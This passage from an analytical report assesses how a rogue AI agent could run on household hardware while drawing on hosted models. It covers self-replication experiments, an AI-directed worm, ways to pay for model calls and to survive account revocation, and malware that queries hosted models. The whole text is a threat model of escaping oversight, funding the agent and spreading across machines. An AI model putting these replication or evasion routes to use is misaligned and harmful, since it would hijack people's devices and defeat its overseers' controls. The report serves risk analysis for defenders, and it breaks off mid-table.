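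Zhou and colleagues propose a much simpler rule, in which the small model tries first and the large one starts over if the small one fails or runs out of time. In their simulation, this solved 73.4% of the faults and used 16.4% less computing than the large model alone, which solved 71.2%. Routing with perfect information about each fault's difficulty would have saved only slightly more, 17.9%. Based on the success rates by difficulty, the small model would finish about 43% of the faults and pass on the rest.

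The simulation doesn't show that this solves the escalation problem, because it relied on information that a working agent wouldn't have. It counted an attempt as failed if the repair did not pass the benchmark's own tests, which amount to an answer key. The largest saving came with a two-hour time limit, which applied to every run anyway, so failed tests must have triggered most escalations and the time limit very few. An agent could use the same rule for tasks with a reliable test, such as whether a program runs or a web page loads, but not for judging whether a plan is sound. The method also doubled the average time per fault from 42 to 85 minutes.

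### Asking for advice

*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) studied a system that had no access to the correct answers while it worked. A cheap Gemini model did each task, and a stronger one could give advice at certain points without taking over. When the system's own coordinating model controlled the requests for advice, it made too few and made them too late. On 50 software faults, it averaged 0.41 requests per task, with 77% of them in the last third of the work, and the system solved 29% of the faults.

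The researchers then added a small controller that takes no account of the cheap model's confidence. It sorts every decision point into one of 24 situations, defined by four stages of the task, three kinds of evidence (no output yet, clean output or an error) and whether the model has already had advice. From practice tasks, it learned in which situations asking paid off, by scoring each task as follows:

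value of a task = 1 if it succeeded, otherwise 0 − price per request × number of requests

The penalty for querying the remote model applies whether or not the task succeeds. With this controller, the system queried the remote model an average of 2.8 times per task and solved 48% of the faults. When it queried about as often but at random moments, it solved 28%.

| Tasks | Cheap model alone | With advice at learned moments | Strong model alone |
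|---|---|---|---|
| Software faults | 18.0% for $11.48 | 48.0% for $22.09 | 62.0% for $45.90 |
| Work in a computer terminal | 21.3% for $9.76 | 34.7% for $24.93 | 51.3% for $60.99 |
| Telecom customer service | 72.5% for $5.07 | 93.3% for $7.77 | 98.3% for $22.50 |

The dollar figures are for a whole evaluation, not one task. On the terminal tasks, which varied more, a fixed rule of asking the remote model for help at the start, at the end and when progress stalled did as well as the learned controller, so what the controller learns may not carry over to an agent whose tasks keep changing.

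Some software tasks still failed when the advice was well timed, 58% of them mainly because the cheap model didn't act on relevant advice. Both Gemini models ran on Google's servers, and the cheap one is not household-size. The small models in the document experiment had trouble following instructions with several parts, so a local model might be even worse at following a complicated plan.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a commercial version in which the cheaper model decides when to call a stronger one for advice. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with advice from Opus 4.6. Sonnet 4.6, which is stronger than Haiku, gained only 2.7 points from the same adviser on a set of software bugs, though its cost per task fell by 11.9%. The gains come from different tests, so they aren't strictly comparable, but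 they fit the pattern of weaker models benefiting more.

The advice is short, typically 400 to 700 tokens, so an agent could easily save it and use it after losing its account. The request reveals more than the advice does, because the adviser also reads the two models' shared history.

### How quickly household models catch up

All of these results describe pairs of models at one moment, and both local and remote models keep improving. The most direct measure of the lag between them is Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a top gaming card, but it dates from August 2025 and rests largely on public benchmarks.

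The analysis *how far behind are open models*, on the forum LessWrong, compares open-weight models of any size with the best closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models trail by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. If household-size models show the same pattern, the real lag for a model that runs on a gaming card could be well over a year.

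Small models nonetheless improved quickly, according to data from 2026. Zhou and colleagues ran 36 open-weight models, released between mid-2024 and early 2026, on the same software faults with the same harness. Over that period, models under 40 billion parameters went from solving almost none of the faults to solving 61.2%. The best of them, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, would take 17.5 GB at 4 bits, so a 32 GB computer could hold it. It also did much better than the smaller model in the comparison by difficulty, which the researchers chose because that model finished in fewer steps. The size of the gap therefore depends a good deal on which small model an agent uses.

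But SWE-bench Verified is a public benchmark, and small models do worse on broader measures. On Artificial Analysis' index, the laptop-size Inkling 2 Mini scores below GPT-6 Luna, which is itself far from the frontier. In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, Ahmad Osman predicted that by late 2027 a single 32 GB gaming card would run a model as capable as GLM-5.2, one of the largest open models of 2026. He called the estimate conservative, but it is one speaker's forecast, and machines with the more common 8 GB cards will be further behind.

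How much a one-year lag affects a rogue agent depends on whether its task gets harder over time. A broken web form is no harder to repair in 2027 than in 2026. Once a household-size model can do such a task reliably, the agent no longer needs help with it, however much the best remote models have improved. In the 50-step example, if a new local model succeeds on 97% of hard steps instead of 90%, it finishes 60% of tasks alone, and the remote model adds 14 percentage points instead of 45.

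Revoking remote access also loses most of its effect as that gap closes. Suppose an agent has remote access only 20% of the time, for example because its accounts last 6 hours and take a day to replace, and each task falls entirely inside or outside a period of access. With the older local model, it finishes 38% of its tasks on average, about half of what it would finish with constant access. With the newer one, it finishes 63%, not far below the 74% it would finish with constant access.

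Every experiment in this section used tasks of fixed difficulty, but some of a rogue agent's tasks get harder as the people trying to stop it get better models. If defenders use a new model to find and repair weaknesses in their software, an agent whose model is a year older has to find a weakness they missed. The agent's local model can therefore improve every month without making the agent any more likely to succeed.

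Defenders are often slow, though, so a rough rule compares two delays. Let L be the number of months the agent's model trails the frontier, and D the number of months defenders take to act on a new model's findings. The agent's model is likely to be good enough when L is smaller than D. If a company checks and repairs its software within a month of each new model release, D is 1, and an agent with a year-old model would be at a clear disadvantage. If nobody has updated a home router for two years, D is 24, and the same agent would need no remote help. The rule leaves out a good deal, including the attacker's advantage of needing only one way in. Months are also a crude unit, because the same L means a larger capability gap if progress speeds up.

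Replication involves both kinds of task. Downloading a harness and starting it on a new machine has a fixed difficulty, and small models may already be able to do it. The difficulty of getting into a machine that someone maintains, and staying there once that person starts looking for the agent, depends on how well that person defends it.

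## Replication experiments with and without a commercial provider

To copy itself to a new machine, an agent has to gain access, install what it needs and start the copy. If it can also transfer a capable model, the copy needs no provider. Otherwise, the copy has to use a model running elsewhere for its reasoning. Experiments since 2025 suggest that moving the harness is fairly easy but moving a large model is much harder.

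### Testing the parts separately

*RepliBench*, published in 2025 by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests frontier models, was an early set of tests for these skills. It divides replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping that copy running while people try to regain control. With ten attempts at each task, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and above 50% on the hardest versions of 9 groups. The models handled cloud companies' websites and cryptocurrency payments well but failed completely at a simulated identity check. Such checks could also stop an agent from opening some accounts.

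AISI's trends report of December 2025 found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. Models were still better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and holding on to them, and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate outside the laboratory. One reason is that RepliBench tests each ability separately. If the stages were independent, an agent that passed each of four stages 60% of the time would pass all four only 13% of the time.

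AISI's May 2026 results are about breaking into networks, not replication. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. AISI cautioned that these results don't show how the models would do against defended company systems.

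### Hosted models that install another model's weights

Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested the stages together in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May 2026. An agent had to find a planted weakness in a web application on a second machine, take full control of that machine, and then install a model and a harness there. A run counted as a success once the new copy answered a request.

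The open-weight models in the test copied themselves. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with about 119 GB of files.

| Model doing the work | Model it installed | Runs | Refusals | Took full control of the target | Got the copy working |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 0 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 43 | 6 | 100% | 16% |
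| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 40 | 4 | 97% | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 50 | 3 | 96% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 127 | 42 | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 82 | 46 | 94% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 124 | 77 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 26 | 1 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 0 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 59 | 11 | 58% | 33% |

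The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. If refusals count as failures, Opus 4.6 falls to 73%, Qwen3.6-27B to 27% and GPT-5.4 to 15%. Excluding refusals makes sense for the open-weight models, whose refusals can be removed. An agent that relies on a hosted model can't remove that model's refusals, so the lower figures are probably the better guide for hosted models. Even those figures aren't a firm limit, because the refusals were inconsistent and depended on how the researchers worded the request.

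Qwen3.6-27B, which ran on a single data-centre card with 80 GB of memory, matched GPT-5.4 at 33%. These rates come from 48 and 36 runs, so either true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%, and the tie doesn't establish that the two models are equally capable.

The older hosted models almost always broke into the target. Opus 4 took control of it in every run but got the new model working in only 2 of 36, and GPT-5 never got it working. Over the following months, models improved at the work after the break-in, which meant moving a very large set of files and getting the model to run. A split design would have skipped most of that work. Palisade did not test one, but its results suggest that one could have spread more reliably in 2025 than an agent that carried a large model with it.

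When the hosted model Opus 4.6 succeeds, the new machine runs Qwen3.5-122B, whose own success rate was only 19%. That copy could make further copies at Opus's rate only if it could also call Opus.

### Copies of copies

To test whether copies could copy themselves, the researchers saved a working copy of Qwen3.5-122B and set it to attack a new machine with a different weakness. It succeeded in 10 of 114 runs (9%). At a third machine, 6 of 94 runs succeeded (6%), not counting another 327 that ended in refusal. The researchers attribute the high refusal rate to the target's name, which appeared in the instructions.

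The copies still took control of the later machines in 94% and 96% of those runs, so they had not become worse at breaking in. The failures occurred while they were installing the next copy. Because each step had a different target, the falling rates might reflect differences between machines more than deterioration from copy to copy.

In most of these runs, the researchers' software started each new attempt. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B did everything itself after one initial instruction. Starting in Canada, it copied itself to rented machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. If each step had a 33% chance of success, this model's rate in the main test, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time. The demonstration shows that an unaided chain is possible, but a single chain is little evidence of how often one would work.

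Even a low success rate can sustain growth if each copy gets enough tries. Suppose a copy attacks n suitable machines before someone removes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability p:

new copies per copy = n × p

The population grows on average when this number is above 1. At Opus 4.6's 81%, each copy would need two targets. At 19% it would need six, and at the third machine's 6%, about 16.

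According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, each replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder. An agent could make 240 one-hour attempts in 10 days, but it would need 240 machines to attack, all reachable, vulnerable and equipped with a graphics processor (GPU) large enough for the model. The researchers gave their agents the target's address, and they think finding such machines would likely be the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

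### Captured machines in place of a provider

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm, malware that copies itself from one machine to another, whose attacks are directed by an open-weight model. The model dates from 2025 and fits on one 80 GB GPU. The Toronto-led team found a way for the worm to use machines that can't run the model. They released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smaller connected devices. Each run lasted seven days without human help.

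On average the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and started copies on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Its copies made further copies for about five generations, and seven at most.

Only 5 of the 33 machines were meant to have a GPU. The researchers designed the worm to install its model when it captures one of these. On a machine too weak to run the model, such as a camera, it installs only the harness, which sends queries to a captured machine with a GPU. If that machine is busy or becomes unavailable, the harness uses another.

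This is close to a split design, with a stolen GPU in place of the provider. The main difference is that the weak machines have no local model, so they can't do any reasoning between calls. They still depend on a stronger machine, but no company runs it, reads the requests or can close an account. Guan and colleagues therefore call central safeguards such as refusals and rate limits "structurally irrelevant" to stopping the worm.

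Captured GPUs are also closer to independent routes than resellers that share an upstream provider, because three captured machines may have three owners who have no contact with each other, and cleaning up one machine does not affect the others. The routes can still fail together if a software update fixes the vulnerability they share, or if security companies identify the worm and distribute a way to detect it.

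The main runs didn't test this independence, however. The laboratory had 30 GPUs for 15 simultaneous runs, so it answered every request from a shared pool, which was in effect a provider that never closed the worm's account. The worm "captured" the five GPU machines and started extra copies there, but its reasoning still came from outside the network. Every request also travelled back through the worm's first machine, so disconnecting that machine would have stopped all the copies from reasoning.

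The researchers tested captured GPUs separately. They gave the agent full access to the five machines, now with real GPUs attached, and asked it to install and start the model, then launch a copy that used that model. The agent succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts (69%), compared with 30 of 32 (94%) when the copy could rely on the shared pool. Palisade's older hosted models had the same difficulty and gained access to machines far more often than they got a large model running.

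A captured GPU can also answer only a few requests at once. In this experiment, an 80 GB A100 card could handle about three and a newer workstation card about six. Each run had capacity for roughly ten simultaneous requests, equivalent to two to four cards, and the worm ended up on about 20 machines. At the same ratio, an agent on 1,000 household devices would need something like 80 to 160 captured cards. It could use fewer if its devices waited longer for answers or did routine work with small local models. Reducing the number of captured cards needed is the main reason to give the devices local models.

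### What a stronger model could still add

The worm made up for a fairly weak model mostly by trying again. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who writes a newsletter on AI research, estimates that about 37% of its complete attacks succeeded. If every machine were equally hard and each try independent, at least one of five tries would succeed 90% of the time. Yet after a week the worm had not copied itself to more than a third of the machines, so some were probably much too hard for this model.

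Two-thirds of the failed break-ins came from faulty code or commands, after the model had found the right weakness and chosen a suitable approach. A stronger remote model would probably help, since precise coding is one of the skills that separate small models from large ones. The researchers kept the worm from using any API keys it found on captured machines, but they note that a future worm could use them. Providers' safeguards might keep such a worm from getting a stronger model, although they could not stop it from running on the model it already has.

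The worm also relied heavily on its harness. Small models constantly made errors when installing the worm by themselves, so the researchers wrote tools to install it and left the model to handle exceptions. With these tools, the worm copied itself to 88% of the machines it had taken over. The harness also supplied security information that was not in the model's training data. On three machines with flaws published in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended, the worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts.

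That last result complicates the earlier comparison between a model's age and the speed of defenders. An old model doesn't have to discover a new flaw if the harness can give it a public description of one. For published flaws, how long owners take to install the fix may matter more than how far the agent's model lags behind frontier models.

### Would it work in homes?

Hardware is the clearest reason for doubt. The Toronto model needed an 80 GB card, and Palisade's smallest successful models also ran on one. Almost every home graphics card has far less memory. Palisade replies that Qwen3.6-27B is small enough for a top consumer card. This is reasonable for a well-equipped gaming computer, since the model's weights would take 13.5 GB at 4 bits. But a long task also needs working memory, and Palisade did not measure whether a compressed copy on such a card would still succeed a third of the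 time.

Moving the 119 GB model would also take longer, about 26 hours at a home upload speed of 10 megabits per second, compared with about three for a 13.5 GB one. Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argue that transfers this large would look suspicious on a monitored company network. One of them, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, adds that a model as powerful as Mythos couldn't feasibly copy itself at present because it needs too much hardware.

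The size of the weights is less of an obstacle for an agent that uses a smaller, public model. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent chose to download the weights from Hugging Face, a public library of models, instead of copying them from the first machine. Home connections usually download faster than they upload, and many people download the same files for ordinary reasons. This method would make the agent depend on a public download site, but only once per copy.

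Another objection is that the targets were too easy to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told The Guardian that such test environments were like "soft jelly", a remark repeated in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He expected the results to look far less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring. Every target in both studies had at least one planted weakness, and none had active defences. Palisade's targets also stored login details where an intruder could find them, which real web applications rarely do. In the Toronto network, every machine could reach every other machine.

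Both teams acknowledge these limits. Palisade says its main contribution is the replication that follows a break-in, and that AI models' ability to break in is improving separately. Guan and colleagues say they wanted to measure reasoning and adaptation, not the ability to find rare targets or hide from defenders, and that the basic combination of reasoning, copying and stolen computing power works regardless. They also left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect. These are fair defences of the experiments, but they don't establish how often the attacks would succeed outside the lab. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, warns against applying success rates from one experiment to another, and distinguishes laboratory worms from evidence of uncontrolled spread on the internet.

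O'Reilly's point about monitoring is less reassuring for homes than for companies, because few families have anyone watching for unusual traffic, although many home computers run antivirus software. But most home computers don't offer a web application to the internet, and a home router usually blocks connections started from outside. An agent that got past the router might find several poorly maintained devices, but probably no graphics card large enough for the models in these tests.

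The Toronto worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half of its 33 machines because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. That gives defenders more time than they had with older worms, which repeated the same attack at network speed, but faster models will shorten that time. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who was not directly involved in the work, called it a "wake-up call" in Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*. He also pointed out that defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix weaknesses.

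Weak household devices could help a worm spread even though they can't run its model. Matsuoka gives a mathematical example of two groups of AI agents that can sustain an outbreak together but not separately, because each group infects the other.

The same reasoning applies to GPU machines and household devices. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each captured GPU machine leads to the capture of 0.5 more GPU machines and 4 household devices, while each household device leads to 0.6 more household devices and 0.1 GPU machines. Each group would die out if it could infect only its own kind. In the long run, the combined population changes in each generation by this factor:

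growth = ½ × [(0.5 + 0.6) + √((0.5 − 0.6)² + 4 × 4 × 0.1)] = 1.18

The population therefore grows by about 18% per generation. If household devices never led back to a GPU machine, the 0.1 would become zero, the growth factor would fall to 0.6 and the outbreak would shrink. An agent confined to ordinary homes is closer to that case because it would have few large GPUs within reach. It would have to get its hard reasoning elsewhere, most likely from a paid service.

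## What the remote calls cost and how they could be paid for

Providers of hosted models charge by the token, with one price for the text a customer sends (input) and a higher one for the text the model writes (output). Cached input, which repeats text from a recent request, costs much less because the provider doesn't have to process it again. In late 2026 the official prices, in dollars per million tokens, were:

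| Model | Type | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Frontier | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Frontier | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 3.00 | 0.30 | 15.00 |
| GLM-5.3 (on Cloudflare) | Open-weight | 1.40 | 0.26 | 4.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (off-peak) | Open-weight | 0.66 | 0.022 | 1.98 |

The frontier prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, and the others from Kimi, Cloudflare and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. DeepSeek doubles its prices for 35 hours a week, so an agent that runs continuously costs about 21% more on average than it would at the off-peak rate.

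### Why agents use so many tokens

Someone who asks a chatbot a single question pays for the question and the answer once. An agent pays for the same text again and again, because the harness resends the history at every step. Suppose a session starts with 2,500 tokens of instructions, and each step adds 1,000 more: 600 that the model writes and 400 that come back from a tool. Over n steps:

total input = 2,500 × n + 1,000 × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

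For 20 steps, this comes to 240,000 input tokens, although the last and longest request contains only 21,500. Doubling the session to 40 steps almost quadruples the total.

Tools also increase the number of input tokens. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, the definitions of its browser tools add about 6,600 tokens to every request. An average web page adds another 2,500, which stay in the history for later steps.

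Caching removes much of the cost because, in the 20-step session, 91% of the input repeats text from the step before. Arkolith's *Kimi K3 Puts Open AI Models on a Cost Test* reports that Kimi's developer claims a cache-hit rate above 90% for its service in coding work. If that is right, the session's 91% is close to what happens in practice. At Fable 5.2's prices, caching cuts the cost of the session from $2.40 to about 74 cents, including Anthropic's 25% surcharge for storing new text for five minutes. Output, which caching doesn't make cheaper, accounts for 48 of those 74 cents.

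### A monthly budget

Consider an agent that takes 1,000 steps a day, or one every minute and a half. Each step uses 12,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens, the same figures that the price-comparison site modelcompare.dev uses for a typical agent step. Over 30 days the model calls would cost:

| Model | All steps remote, no caching | All steps remote, 90% of input cached | 10% of steps escalated, no caching |
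|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $3,600 | $1,145 | $360 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $3,600 | $1,210 | $360 |
| Kimi K3 | $1,350 | $475 | $135 |
| GLM-5.3 | $583 | $214 | $58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $330 | $80 | $33 |

The last column assumes no caching because the escalated calls are about 14 minutes apart. By then, Anthropic's basic cache has expired and the local model has added several steps of new text. So an agent that escalates a tenth of its steps saves 60 to 70% of the fully remote bill, rather than 90%. If scattered calls never benefited from the cache, escalating more than about a third of an agent's steps to Fable 5.2 would cost more than using Fable for everything. *OpenPhone* would largely avoid this extra cost because its cloud model's calls are consecutive.

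The budget depends heavily on how many tokens each call uses. If the agent sent a 3,000-token summary instead of its whole history, the $360 would fall to $144, though the remote model would have less information to work with. If hard questions needed 3,000 tokens of reasoning and answer instead of 600, the $360 would instead rise to $648. OpenAI also takes 40% off background requests that allow eight hours for an answer.

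Anthropic's example of an hour's coding, which uses 50,000 input tokens (40,000 of them cached) and 15,000 output tokens, provides a rough check on the $1,145 in the table. At Fable 5.2's token prices, an agent working at that rate around the clock would cost about $495 a month, less than half the table's figure. The volunteer's website assistant, with two escalations a day at 12 cents each, would cost only $7.20 a month.

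The local model also uses electricity:

monthly cost = extra watts ÷ 1,000 × 720 hours × price per kilowatt-hour

Assuming electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a small computer that draws an extra 30 watts on average would add about $4 a month to a household's bill, and a gaming computer that draws an extra 300 watts would add about $43. The household would pay for a rogue agent's electricity, although someone might investigate if the computer's fan never stopped.

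Running a local model saves little money compared with using the cheapest hosted models. At OpenAI's discounted Flex rates, GPT-6 Luna costs 5 cents per million input tokens and 25 cents per million output tokens. With caching, it could do the other 27,000 steps for about $7.50 a month, probably better than a laptop-size model would. Independence from providers is a better reason to run a local model than saving money.

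### What a household device can earn

Bandwidth-sharing apps, which pay people to join residential proxy networks, give some idea of what a device can earn unattended. *6 bandwidth-sharing apps* (Tamayo, 2026) puts typical earnings at about $20 a month, but Tamayo writes for Honeygain, which runs one of the apps. EarnApp, a rival, pays at most $10 a month per internet address in the United States and $5 elsewhere.

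Individual users report earning less than $20 a month. Will's Tech Bench's *HoneyGain Review* describes earning $10.42 in 23 days from one device in London, or about $14 a month. *The Budget Diet* describes usually earning a few dollars a month outside Toronto. These are only two users, but $10 a month seems a reasonable working figure.

Adding devices in the same home probably wouldn't raise this income much. Tamayo suggests it could double what a household earns, whereas Proxyway's *Comparing Popular Proxyware Bandwidth Sharing Apps* argues that devices on one connection share the traffic that one device would get alone. Proxyway's data are from 2022 and it earns commissions from links to the apps, but its explanation is more convincing because buyers want many different IP addresses. Rates can also fall. EarnApp originally paid US users $2 per gigabyte but had cut this to 50 cents by 2022.

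At $10 a month, one household could pay for about 83 calls to Fable 5.2, a frontier model, or fewer than three a day. The agent in the budget makes 100 calls a day and would need the income of 36 households. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a capable open-weight model, it would need three or four. If it also sent short summaries, its bill would be about $11.50 a month, which one household could nearly cover.

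Copies of an agent could also pool their income. If 36 of them faced the same problem, one could buy a plan from the remote model and pass it to the others. Bandwidth income grows with the number of homes, but the amount of hard reasoning the agents need to buy may not. Pooling would help least with tasks that differ from home to home.

Paid work could bring in more. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, and Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1. Suppose a job pays $100 if the client accepts it and takes 500 steps, with caching:

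| | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment per attempt | $17.90 | $41.30 |
| Cost of model calls per attempt | $23.85 | $19.08 |
| Average profit per attempt | −$5.95 | $22.22 |

The fee and the number of steps are illustrative, but they show how a single new release could turn a loss into a profit. At $22 per attempt, the agent could pay its $360 bill with about 16 attempts a month. But the test provides the projects, while a real-world agent would have to find clients who trusted it and perhaps pass an identity check.

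### Competition for computing power

One economic argument is that rogue agents would struggle to support themselves even if they could do useful work. An agent that relies on hosted computing power has to compete for it with every lawful business and every criminal who can use the same models. Those rivals often have more money, and governments may quietly give friendly hackers access to their best systems. Running a model like Kimi K3 independently is also expensive without economies of scale. The same competition helps explain why few people make easy money with AI, because anyone without special skill or knowledge has nothing to offer that a better-funded organisation can't provide with the same tools.

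In the freelance example, each accepted job costs about $46 in model calls, because most attempts fail. Any competitor with the same model could lower its price from $100 towards $46, and the agent's profit would disappear.

Rogue agents may still struggle to afford models that become cheaper and more efficient, because their rivals benefit too. Both frontier models in the table cost 20% less per token than their predecessors, but an agent's ability to earn money depends on how its model compares with its rivals' models. Someone with sole access to GPT-3 in 2011 could probably have made a fortune, but a business built on it today would quickly lose its customers to competitors with current models.

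Competition is a good reason to doubt that rogue agents would grow rich, but a weaker reason to think they couldn't survive. An agent on other people's computers pays no wages, rent or electricity, so it can accept work at prices that would put a company with those costs out of business. Providers also sell at published prices, so an agent can buy a few calls even if its rivals have larger budgets. Competition would matter more the more frontier reasoning an agent needs, and would matter very little if it needs only two answers a day.

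If the agent used stolen access or payment fraud, a victim or the provider would pay for its calls. The agent would still have to compete with criminals for access worth stealing, and find a replacement whenever someone shut that access off. Heavy spending would also be a warning sign. A small business might overlook an extra $7 on its monthly bill but would probably investigate an extra $3,600.

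### The record that payment leaves

Anthropic accepts major credit cards for standard accounts and can arrange invoices for large customers. A card payment links the account to a cardholder and a bank, and an invoice links it to an organisation. DeepSeek deducts charges from a prepaid balance, and each top-up adds a dated transaction. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's cloud marketplace, Anthropic reports the usage to Amazon every hour and Amazon sends the bill, so both companies have a record of the spending.

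These records can outlast the account. If an agent paid for several accounts with one card, a provider that caught the first could use the card to find the others and close them together, so the accounts would not be independent routes.

Bandwidth-sharing apps commonly pay through PayPal once a user has earned a minimum of $5 to $20, so an investigator might be able to trace the agent's income as well as its spending. But a payment record identifies whoever owns the card or account, who may be a victim or a family member who knows nothing about the agent. Banks see the amount and the recipient but not the prompts, so a small payment to an AI company looks like millions of others.

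Revocation adds a cost of its own if each new account requires a fresh payment or the agent loses an unspent balance. Suppose, for illustration, that this costs $5 each time:

monthly replacement cost = $5 × 30 days ÷ (T + R)

If access lasts 5 days and takes 1 day to replace, the agent spends $25 a month on new accounts. If access lasts only 6 hours, it spends $120 a month, 12 times what a typical household connection earns. When access is revoked quickly, an agent that needs only a few answers could therefore spend far more on new accounts than on the calls.

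## Malware that queries hosted models

Criminals and state hackers have infected victims' machines with small programs that query a hosted model and act on its answers. These are the closest real cases to a rogue agent split between a weak local model and a stronger remote one, although people build and run them, and the local part is usually a script rather than a model.

### LameHug and PROMPTFLUX

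Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, found LameHug in July 2025 in phishing emails to government officials, according to MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques. The entry attributes it to APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government. LameHug poses as an image generator while it sends requests in the background to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model hosted on Hugging Face. The model writes Windows commands that gather details of the computer and copy the user's documents. LameHug runs the commands without checking them and sends the results to the hackers' server.

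Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) calls the same program PROMPTSTEAL and describes it as the first malware the group's analysts had seen querying a language model in a live operation. The model's task wasn't difficult, since an ordinary script could have contained the same commands, but leaving them out of the file gave security software less to recognise. Using a hosted model also kept the program small. By the memory formula, a 32-billion-parameter model takes 16 GB at 4 bits, which is far too large for an email attachment.

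Neither Google nor MITRE records anyone cutting off LameHug's access, and Google found newer samples, so its development continued. It isn't clear that there was one key to revoke. Google thinks the program probably used stolen credentials, whereas *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* (Fishbein, 2026) lists it as having no observed embedded key. Revoking access would have come too late for many victims, because the program needed only a couple of answers from the model on each machine. APT28 could also have run the model on its own server, since the weights are public, although defenders could then have looked for that server.

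In early June 2025, Google's analysts found PROMPTFLUX, a dropper (a program that installs other software). It uses Google's Gemini to rewrite its own code so that antivirus programs won't recognise it. One version requests a complete rewrite every hour. Google judged that the malware's developers were still testing it. They had disabled some unfinished features and limited the number of calls to Gemini, and the program could not break into a device or network.

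Google disabled the assets behind PROMPTFLUX. It could act directly because the malware queried Google's own service, whereas stopping LameHug would have required Hugging Face to act on what others had found. Google also used the case to train Gemini to refuse such requests. That training still applies if the same people return with a new account after losing access.

### From writing code to choosing actions

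The February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes HONESTCUE, malware that has Gemini write the code for its second stage. That code downloads and runs another piece of malware. Google suspects that one person or a small group made HONESTCUE as a proof of concept. Its requests are hard for a provider to judge because they look like ordinary programming questions to anyone who doesn't know what the rest of the program does.

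PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that the security company ESET first identified, gives the model more control. According to the May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it sends Gemini a goal and a description of the phone's screen. Gemini replies with an action, such as a tap or a swipe at a certain position, and the program carries it out. Phone agents such as *OpenPhone* work in much the same way, but PROMPTSPY has no local model, so it has to send every such decision to the provider.

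In September, researchers at Cisco Talos reported a Windows program called CLOSEDQUORUM that uses four hosted models. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) explains that the program gives each model the same short list of actions (steal data, inject code or make itself harder to remove) and carries out the one chosen most often. CLOSEDQUORUM doesn't need the server that ordinary malware gets its orders from, which defenders can find and block. Blocking the AI services it uses instead would also cut off their legitimate users.

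The backdoor with the most open-ended use of a model comes from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November. LLMjacking means using stolen credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. One intruder had used such access to run agents and relay services. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that this intruder also installed a backdoor that queried an upstream model to reason through instructions and then executed commands locally. A split design divides the work in the same way, but TechRadar describes the backdoor in only one sentence, without naming the model or stating how long the backdoor worked. The backdoor was also packaged in a container, a format common on cloud servers, so it is weak evidence about home computers.

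| Program | Hosted model | What the model contributed | Known use | Action against its access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug (PROMPTSTEAL) | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Commands to collect files and system details | Phishing of Ukrainian officials | None recorded by Google or MITRE |
| PROMPTFLUX | Gemini 1.5 Flash | New versions of the program's own code | Testing only | Google disabled its assets |
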